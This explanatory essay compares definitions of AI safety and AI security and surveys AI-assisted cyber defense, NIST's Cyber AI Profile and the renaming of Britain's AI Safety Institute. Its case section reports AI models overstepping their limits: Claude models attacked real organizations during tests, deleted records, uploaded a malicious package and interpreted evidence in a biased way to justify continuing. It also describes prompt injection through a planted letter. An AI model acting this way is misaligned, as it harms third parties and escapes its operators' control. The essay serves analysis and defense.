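Qi and colleagues describe the difference mathematically. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, or harm, when a model with weights θ receives input x. To prevent accidents, developers usually choose θ to minimize the average loss over the inputs they expect in ordinary use. To resist attacks, they choose θ to minimize the largest loss over all the inputs an attacker could produce.

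The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the same flaw. Suppose one letter in a million happens to contain a phrase that makes the booking agent release a patient's file. A hospital that receives 200 letters a day would expect such a letter about once in 14 years, and might sensibly spend its money elsewhere. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in the first letter they send, so a hospital concerned about attacks might decide to fix the flaw. Qi and colleagues add that developers can't always improve average and worst-case performance together.

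The intent rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing what people intended. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a gray area in which casual users type hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Some deliberate harm also involves no attack on an AI system. For example, a fraudster who asks an unrestricted model for a convincing scam letter has no safeguards to bypass. Lin, Sun and Shroff put deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, although their formal definition covers only attacks on AI systems.

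### Why risk management needs both

Qi and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security partly by the direction of the harm. Safety aims to prevent harm that a system does to the world around it, while security aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. They argue that, whatever definitions people prefer, anyone managing the risks of AI must explicitly include both sets of objectives.

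Some worry that academics could call for regulation of "AI safety", assuming the term includes protection against attacks, while officials who are used to separating safety from security in other fields write rules that cover only accidents. Both groups would think they had agreed, but the rules would leave out protection against attackers.

Something similar happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a framework for managing their safety risks, but it still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers also considered cybersecurity. Congress followed with legislation in 2022. This is the most persuasive evidence Qi and colleagues offer, because it shows a gap that persisted under a safety framework and took years to close.

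Qi and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They searched the 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in discussing AI security problems. A word count can't show how well the developers defended the model, since they may have tested some attacks and called the work safety. Qi and colleagues also cite a National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems that excluded research on adversaries. But DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on adversarial attacks separately, so the exclusion may reflect a deliberate division of labor.

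Conversely, a team that thinks only about determined attackers may reject a simple measure because those attackers could get around it. A pop-up asking a clerk to confirm an outside address won't stop a skilled fraudster, but it would prevent many ordinary mistakes.

Tallam argues that security should come first because attackers can undo unsecured safety measures. Qi and colleagues agree that security is often a precondition for safety. The argument is sound for any measure that an attacker has reason to disable, but it doesn't follow that security work should always be funded first. A hospital could protect its diagnostic model perfectly against tampering and still harm patients if the model was inaccurate.

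### Three cases

#### A wrong answer about refunds

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer they have 60 days to return a coat, when the shop allows 30. This is a failure of AI security under the wider definition, because the chatbot departed from what the shop intended, but a failure of safety under the intent rule. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* classifies misinformation from chatbots as a safety failure.

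Neither "security" nor "safety" sounds like a natural label here, because security staff would have no intruder to look for and nobody is in danger. Most organizations would call it a wrong answer and correct it. The intent rule covers the case only because it defines safety to include unintended harm to institutions, which makes "safety" nearly as broad as "security" is under the wider definition.

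If the customer had typed "I'm the manager, confirm 60 days" to get the answer, the intent rule would make this a security case. The shop's loss would be the same, but the difference could matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States a company with no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails, a court might find that the company did not cause the harm.

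#### A planted instruction

The referral letter with a hidden instruction for the booking agent to send out a patient's file is a security problem under either definition, because an attacker planted the instruction and the agent departed from its task.

A small change separates them again. A family doctor might end a genuine letter with "Please send the full file to our office" and give an out-of-date address. If the agent obeys, the file still goes to a stranger. The agent has the same weakness, which is that it treats text in a letter as an instruction, but the doctor meant no harm. A hospital that divided its staff strictly by the intent rule would assign one flaw to two teams, and neither team could be sure a case was theirs until someone had worked out why the request was in the letter.

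#### A breach without a human attacker

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to it.

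Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognized that they were real. Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, after publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026.

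In that first report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

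Anthropic was judging its own models, and METR, an outside evaluation group, has agreed to investigate independently. The September conclusion is still credible because it reflects worse on Anthropic's models than the July one did. The misconfiguration also mattered, as Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But misconfiguration can't explain a separate case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

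The wider definition covers these incidents only if "intended objectives" includes limits that nobody wrote down. Nobody intended the models to attack real companies, but none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. By Anthropic's account, the models never abandoned their assigned exercises for another goal, although in some cases they tried to stop. They did damage by pursuing the stated objective too single-mindedly.

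The incidents count as safety issues under the intent rule, because *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists only people and organizations as possible adversaries. That would seem odd to the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted, because its security team would have to find out what the model had accessed, close the security gap and restore the data, as it would after a break-in by a criminal.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, resolves this by giving the two sides of such an event different names. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the term that federal agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since September 2026. An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they define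 the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the actions.

An AI system causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. A single event can be both, so Anthropic could log a control incident while the company that lost its records dealt with a cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents, such as an agent making unauthorized payments, have nothing to do with computer security.

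The agencies count actions that result from a malicious prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The agent's response to the planted line in the referral letter would therefore not be a control incident. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the operator told the models to attack something. They are probably still control incidents, since the definition includes implicit limits, and telling a model that it has no internet access implies that it should not attack real companies.

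### How Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the government was renaming it the AI Security Institute.

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. These examples are all dangers that people create with AI, and they do not include attacks on AI systems, so "security" here mostly meant security from AI.

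The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

Critics saw the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a retreat. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI institute's scope, and he feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025) reports a similar complaint from the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the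 International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the new name as part of a British turn away from AI safety and toward American priorities. The United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025.

Others objected on different grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks made "under the banner of security" could clear AI models for military use before they were ready. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought the institute should help organizations adopt AI instead of focusing on narrow risks.

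Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) replied to some of these concerns in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science and technology committee. He wrote that the department was dealing with bias through other programs, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that the change met public expectations of such an institute. Birtwistle had called the change out of step with what the public wanted, but neither cited a survey. Unlike the press release, the letter also mentioned risks that might come "from the models themselves", without a malicious user.

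The institute's later work bears out that part of the letter. Its May 2025 research agenda included AI alignment and control, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The institute's (UK AISI's) alignment team said it was studying AI systems that might pursue harmful courses of action outside human control. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* offers funding for work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Birtwistle was right that bias had been dropped, but research on dangers that involve no attacker continued under the new name.

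This mixed record helps explain why observers still describe the change in opposite ways. Birtwistle called it a "significant narrowing of focus", while OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of government policies, attributes the new name to "a broader mandate". The institute took on more work on crime and less on social harms.

"Safety" and "security" still do not have separate meanings. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute "a security research body", then list underdeveloped "AI security themes" under a heading about AI safety. The institute's use of "security" fits neither definition. It covers models that cause harm on their own, which Lin, Sun and Shroff would classify as safety. It leaves out bias, although a diagnostic model that misses more tumors in one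 group of patients than in another does not meet the hospital's objectives.

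## AI security as using AI to defend conventional systems

"AI security" can also mean using AI to defend conventional systems, such as a payroll database or a hospital's network. Badman and Kosinski, in IBM's explainer *What is AI security?*, define it as "the process of using AI to enhance an organization's security posture". They also briefly describe two other meanings, one about attackers who use AI and one about securing AI deployments. IBM sells security products that use AI, so the page is good evidence of how a vendor uses the term.

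### Naming security after its tools

English speakers often name a service after the technology it uses. Laser surgery is surgery with lasers, and biometric security uses fingerprints or faces to decide who may enter. Naming the technology is useful to buyers because a network monitor that follows fixed rules makes different mistakes from one that relies on a trained model, and running it takes different skills.

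Defenders have used various types of AI for decades, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail. If "refund" is 20 times as common in spam, finding it in a new message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 20. The filter combines such ratios for all the words in the message. It learns them from example mail, without anyone writing a rule about refunds, so it is a trained model that defends an inbox.

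Products such as spam filters and intrusion detection systems were named after the job they did, which made clear to buyers what was being protected. Someone who has built such filters for twenty years could fairly object to being told that "AI security" properly means something else, but this history is better evidence for the practice than for calling it "AI security".

### How the tools work

#### Detecting unusual traffic

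Anomaly detection starts with a record of normal activity. The hospital's network tool logs which machines connect to each other, when, and how much data they exchange. It uses several weeks of logs to build what Badman and Kosinski call a baseline. It then compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

For example, an X-ray machine might send an average of 2 gigabytes to the archive each night, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation between nights) of 0.2 gigabytes. A simple score for tonight's volume, x, is z = (x − μ) / σ, where μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. If the machine sends 3 gigabytes tonight, z is 5, far outside the normal range. Real tools combine many such measurements.

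This method can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, because it doesn't need a description of the attack. However, it detects unusual activity, whether or not that activity is malicious. It would raise an alarm over a new scanner with larger image files, but it might miss an intruder who logged in with a nurse's password during the nurse's usual shift.

#### Recognizing malware

Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware. The traditional way to catch it is to compare each file with fingerprints of known malware, but an attacker can defeat an exact fingerprint by changing one character of the program.

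A malware classifier learns from a large collection of programs that analysts have labeled harmful or harmless. Software turns each program into a list of features, such as whether it opens every file on the disk or contacts an unfamiliar server. Training finds the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. The model gives each new file a score, and a hospital might block files above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to an analyst. The model may detect a new strain of ransomware even if it shares no fingerprint with older ones, because the ransomware still has to open files and encrypt them.

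Attackers can practice against these products too. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker used AI agents to test malicious code against different security tools.

#### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the 10,098 alarms are real. If each took five minutes to check, one day's alarms would take about 840 hours.

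In general, let p be the share of events that are malicious, d the share of malicious events that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Raising d from 99% to 100% adds only one true alarm a day. Reducing f from 1% to 0.01% cuts the false alarms to about 100 a day, so that roughly half of all alarms are real. When attacks are this rare, f has to be about as small as p before staff can take an alarm seriously. A hospital comparing products would learn much more from the number of false alarms each one raised on the hospital's network in a week than from a claim of "99% accuracy".

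#### Sorting alerts with language models

Language models can help shorten the queue of alarms. When an alarm arrives, software collects the context, such as who owns the machine, what it did in the past hour, and how earlier alarms of the same type turned out. The model then summarizes this in plain language and suggests a priority or a verdict. An analyst decides what to do.

The model will also make mistakes. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones, the analysts would see about 500 false alarms and 89 true ones. Their workload would fall by 94%, and 15% of the alarms they saw would be real, but about ten more attacks would go undetected each day. That could still be an improvement, since people who have to read 10,098 alarms will probably miss some attacks too.

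#### Finding and patching flaws in code

The other tools respond to attacks, but AI can also look for the weaknesses that make attacks possible. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain how the seven systems that reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did this.

Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that doesn't need AI. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for crashes. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. Fuzzing works less well when inputs have to follow complicated rules. For example, random changes to a medical record in a strict format rarely produce another valid record, so the program rejects most of them before they reach much of its code.

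A language model can help by reading the code and writing a short script that produces valid inputs for the fuzzer. It can also pick out suspicious passages and try to write an input that triggers a flaw in each. Even its failed attempts can be useful starting points for the fuzzer. Unlike most alarms about network traffic, an input that reliably crashes the program proves that something is wrong, and anyone can check it by running it.

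To patch the flaw, each system had the model change the code, then rebuilt the program and reran the crashing input to confirm that it no longer caused a crash. Nearly all the systems also ran the project's own tests to check that the change hadn't broken anything else. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again.

A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong, for example by blocking one crashing input without fixing the cause. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler patching agents on the competition's flaws and had two reviewers check the resulting patches by hand. Running the language models cost about $340, while the review took two person-weeks.

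### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final, in August 2025, is one of the best tests of this technology because the organizers knew where most of the flaws were, having planted them in real open-source software. Most of the planted flaws resembled old ones, but the organizers wrote them by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. A patch was worth up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. Late or inaccurate submissions lost points.

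Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the competitors had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 such flaws. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, and the cost was about $152 per task, although that figure presumably excludes two years of engineering.

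Not all of these results required a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions, and it could find 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs tend to follow stricter rules. Many of the flaws the fuzzer missed did require a language model.

The ranking mostly reflected which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and built much of that lead after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had little reason to play down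 that team's technology.

False alarms also affected the ranking, as third-placed Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions. To test alert sorting, the competition also sent the teams 13 reports of possible flaws, eight of which were real. The two teams with the best scores asked a language model whether a report was real, while some others accepted a report only after finding a crash that matched it. Thirteen reports are too few to show which approach is better.

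DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important software already in use. They had found 83 by the time the program ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is more direct evidence that the systems are useful, since real programs may not contain the kinds of flaws that organizers plant.

### Project Glasswing

The models in that final are now more than a year old. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

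Anthropic's Project Glasswing, started in April 2026, gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026), relying on Anthropic's account, reports that about 50 partners took part at first and had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Outsiders can't check most of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it.

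Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of its findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed the November 2 figures, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Findings in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates | 1,654 |
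| Listed, but withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Garrity concludes that the project is overwhelming the people, often volunteers, who maintain open-source software. Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger between September and November, but marked only 15 more as fixed.

The size of the gap depends on what the fixes are compared with. Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them, so the 37,966 candidates are not a count of flaws. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the candidates but about 4% of the findings that reached maintainers. That share is still low and doesn't seem to be rising, since it was 6% on May 22, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's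 coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

The ledger may also miss some fixes. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, about twice the number marked fixed. Anthropic regards patches as a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed flaws, but warns that they take a long time to appear. Of the 442 flaws, VulnCheck found only two that attackers had exploited. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but defenders who find flaws first also hope that nobody will exploit them.

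Human review of AI-generated vulnerability reports is a bottleneck. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, but he had to read all 34 to find that out. Anthropic faces the same limit. It wrote in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It now offers maintainers a scanner they can run on request, and some have asked to receive unverified reports in bulk. Both approaches get findings to maintainers sooner but leave the checking to them.

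### The attack on HAWK

AI can also test a design before anyone relies on it, even a purely mathematical one. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Its international design team included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature methods now in use.

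*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for new signature standards. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to solve a hard problem about how two lattices match up. Mathematicians had already proved that this problem would become easier for anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice. A square grid, for example, is symmetric in that it looks the same after a quarter turn. Mathematicians did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could use until Mythos found one.

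For a small version called HAWK-256, the discovery cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, and compact keys were part of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it the following month.

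Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly gave advice on managing the project. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but anyone can check the result by choosing a key, running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key.

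At the same time, Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to check. Mythos found a faster attack on a version of AES weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack would require an impossible amount of data, so nobody could run it and researchers had to verify it by reading the mathematics. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the attack, which the model had found in about a week. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an independent commentary, calls the two results very different in quality.

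HAWK is an unusually clear example of using AI to protect a conventional system, because nothing in HAWK depends on a trained model. The messages people would one day have signed with it needed protection from forgery, and AI was only used to find the weakness. The discovery came before anyone had deployed HAWK, so no one had to replace it.

### What holds defenders back

Most defensive work involves systems already in use, where mistakes do more harm. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defense, so the hospital has no standard way to compare two vendors' claims. The experts GAO consulted also cited poor data, high costs, a shortage of people who understand AI, and difficulty fitting new tools into old systems.

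GAO lists 16 options for policymakers without recommending any of them. One is to require human authorization before an AI tool takes a consequential action. Another is to keep a fallback, such as rule-based software or a manual procedure, for critical tasks in case the AI fails. GAO also suggests maintaining the workforce's existing skills, which staff would need to carry out a manual procedure.

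In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, argues that the main obstacles are not technical. The post opens with a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems while defenders face "political" ones. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection. A hospital may know how to update an old server but lack the money, or a ward willing to go without its computers for an hour.

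Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the rest of Chismon's argument. Automated tools work best when they can tell whether they have succeeded. Attackers usually can, because an exploit either works or fails. Defenders often can't, since a month without incidents might mean that the defenses held or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may do the attacker very little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between such a mistake and an attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

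For example, if the hospital in the false-alarm calculation let its detector disconnect a machine after every alarm, it would interrupt harmless activity 9,999 times a day to stop 99 attacks. Those interruptions could disrupt the hospital as much as a ransomware attack would.

Chismon leaves room for defenders to use AI. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarizing intelligence for analysts. By those standards, the hospital could reasonably let a model disconnect a receptionist's laptop, which affects one person and takes a minute to undo, but it should not let the model disconnect the server that holds the operating schedule.

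The argument applies less well to finding and fixing flaws in code, because software can confirm that a crash has stopped and that the tests still pass, using a copy rather than a live system. But Project Glasswing suggests that the problem returns at the next stage. Maintainers still have to decide which reports deserve their time, and every organization that uses the software has to install the fix.

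### Why AI might still favor defenders

Some of the most optimistic statements about AI in cyber defense come from Chismon's own agency, the NCSC. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* quotes an NCSC official who said the British government was finding vulnerabilities with AI that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC on how AI could bring "game-changing improvements for defence", including by making systems harder to attack.

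The best reason for this optimism is that defenders can move first. A developer can scan a program before releasing it and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. HAWK was still a proposal when its designers learned of the weakness. This advantage is smaller for software already in use, especially open-source software, because attackers can scan the same code. Language models are also starting to automate exploit writing, which makes attacks faster and cheaper, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank.

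Defenders can also remove code instead of repairing it. An attack surface is everything in a system that an attacker can reach, and each unused feature adds to it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had flagged 493 ways to reduce the attack surface of 25 open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Flake, whose maxim Chismon quotes, supported the work and called attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". Removing code also removes flaws that nobody has found yet, which avoids much of the sorting that has slowed Glasswing. But someone may depend on a feature that defenders want to remove, and persuading them to give it up is the kind of political problem that Flake described.

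It isn't yet clear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Martin reports that by September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may be ahead, or attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools or good at hiding their use of them.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) rejects the idea that defenders must fight AI with AI, partly because fast, automated attacks are not new. WannaCry, which disrupted the National Health Service in 2017, spread from network to network without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited about two months earlier. Better tools for finding flaws would not have helped hospitals that had not installed the patch, but a tool that made updates safer to install might have.

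The NCSC is trying to build such defenses. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Chismon acknowledges nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and tells organizations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime.

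## AI security as one name for all three

A government that uses AI agents to defend its networks has to protect those agents, and its attackers may have agents of their own. Some specialists therefore use "AI security" as a single name for protecting AI systems, defending other systems with AI, and guarding against harm that AI does.

Schneier takes this position in a short November 2026 post about an AI security conference in San Francisco. He advises individual researchers to understand which of the three topics they are working on, and the community to work on all of them. He uses the term for all three, describing the event as an "AI security conference" that had good talks on each topic, but he does not define the topics in detail or argue for grouping them.

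### NIST's three focus areas

NIST has worked out a similar division in much more detail. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance, sort the subject into three "focus areas":

- **Secure** is about managing the cybersecurity problems that arise when an organization brings in AI systems. It covers the systems themselves, their supply chains, and the other data and software they rely on.
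- **Defend** is about using AI to improve cyber defense, and about the difficulties of doing so.
- **Thwart** is about building resilience against attackers who use AI.

Secure corresponds to security of AI and Defend to security with AI. Thwart covers only part of security from AI, because it leaves out AI systems that do harm without an attacker. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* describes Thwart more broadly as "protecting the enterprise from AI", but every threat it lists under Thwart is something an attacker would do. It lists inaccurate results and model drift under Secure, so the booking agent's mistaken cancellations would fit better there than under Thwart.

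#### How the areas fit the Cybersecurity Framework

The Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary list of results that a good security program should achieve. The Framework's six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST divides the functions into categories, and the categories into a total of 106 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having trained staff, and the organization decides how to reach it.

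A profile adapts this list to a particular setting. NIST has already made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The AI profile has a table with a row for each of the 106 outcomes and a column for each focus area. The entries give a proposed priority, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), and points to consider. Some entries under Defend also suggest ways AI could help. Where AI changes nothing, the entry reads "Standard cybersecurity practices apply."

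For example, PR.AT-01, an outcome in the Protect function, requires staff to have enough training to do general tasks with cybersecurity risks in mind. Megas and colleagues give it top priority in all three areas but recommend different training for each.

| Focus area | What staff should learn | How the hospital might apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | The limits of models, hostile inputs, and how a model gets worse as conditions change | Radiologists learn that images from a new scanner may confuse the diagnostic model |
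| Defend | How to monitor AI agents and spot invented, biased or manipulated output before acting on it | Network analysts check a model's summary of an alarm against the logs |
| Thwart | New attacks that use AI, such as scam messages tailored to one person | Clerks learn to call back before obeying a voice message that sounds like the director |

A hospital could offer any one of these courses as "AI security training" and leave the other two groups of staff unprepared.

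For other outcomes, even the priorities differ. Understanding legal and contractual requirements has priority 1 under Defend and 3 under the other two areas, partly because defensive AI tools handle logs and other sensitive data, which brings privacy obligations. Monitoring outside service providers has priority 2 under Defend and Thwart but 1 under Secure, because many organizations rent their AI. Deciding how much risk to accept has priority 1 only under Thwart. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" and tell organizations to adjust them. They also warn that a priority of 3 does not mean an outcome is unimportant.

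#### What NIST calls the whole

In its announcement of the draft, NIST describes the focus areas as overlapping, and an illustration shows them as three circles with the words "AI-aware cybersecurity" where all three meet. Some of the table's entries overlap too. For the outcome on monitoring hardware and software, the Defend column includes advice to watch AI systems for unexpected behavior, such as writing files they have no reason to write, because an attacker may have manipulated them. This is security of AI, although the column covers AI as a defensive tool.

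In its title, NIST treats the whole subject as cybersecurity applied to AI rather than calling it "AI security", and the draft covers only cybersecurity. When Megas and colleagues mention "AI security threats", they seem to mean threats to AI systems, since their example of a control is tracking where data came from. They leave "AI" undefined so that the guidance will stay useful as the technology changes. Their examples of AI systems include search engines and expert systems as well as language models.

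Readers have found the division hard to follow in places. NIST received more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, and commenters repeatedly asked it to clarify what the focus areas cover and how they relate. A summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy at one point lists the areas as "Secure, Detect, Thwart" instead of "Secure, Defend, Thwart", an easy mistake because Detect is one of the Framework's six functions.

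The December 2025 draft is an early one. In March 2026, NIST's record of the document listed no later version. NIST planned to release an initial public draft during 2026. Its roadmap also includes a third public workshop, a possible second public draft and a final version.

*NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes a separate NIST draft on using AI to help organizations apply the Cybersecurity Framework, whereas the Profile applies the Framework to AI. A colleague who asked for "NIST's guide to AI and the Cybersecurity Framework" could reasonably receive either document.

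### Earlier three-part schemes

The European standards organization ETSI had already made much the same division in 2019, when it set up a group on "Securing Artificial Intelligence." The group had three topics, though its name describes only the first: protecting AI from attack, using AI to improve security, and defending against AI, whether AI itself is the problem or attackers use it to improve other attacks.

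ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, made a similar division in a December 2020 report on threats to AI. It distinguished cybersecurity for AI, AI that supports cybersecurity, and malicious use of AI. The report is about the first, and it uses the division mainly to show what it leaves out.

Chinese authors have used broader classifications. In 2018, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published a white paper on AI security that covered risks, applications and management. The risks ranged from flaws in algorithms to social problems such as unemployment. The applications included using AI to protect networks and public safety.

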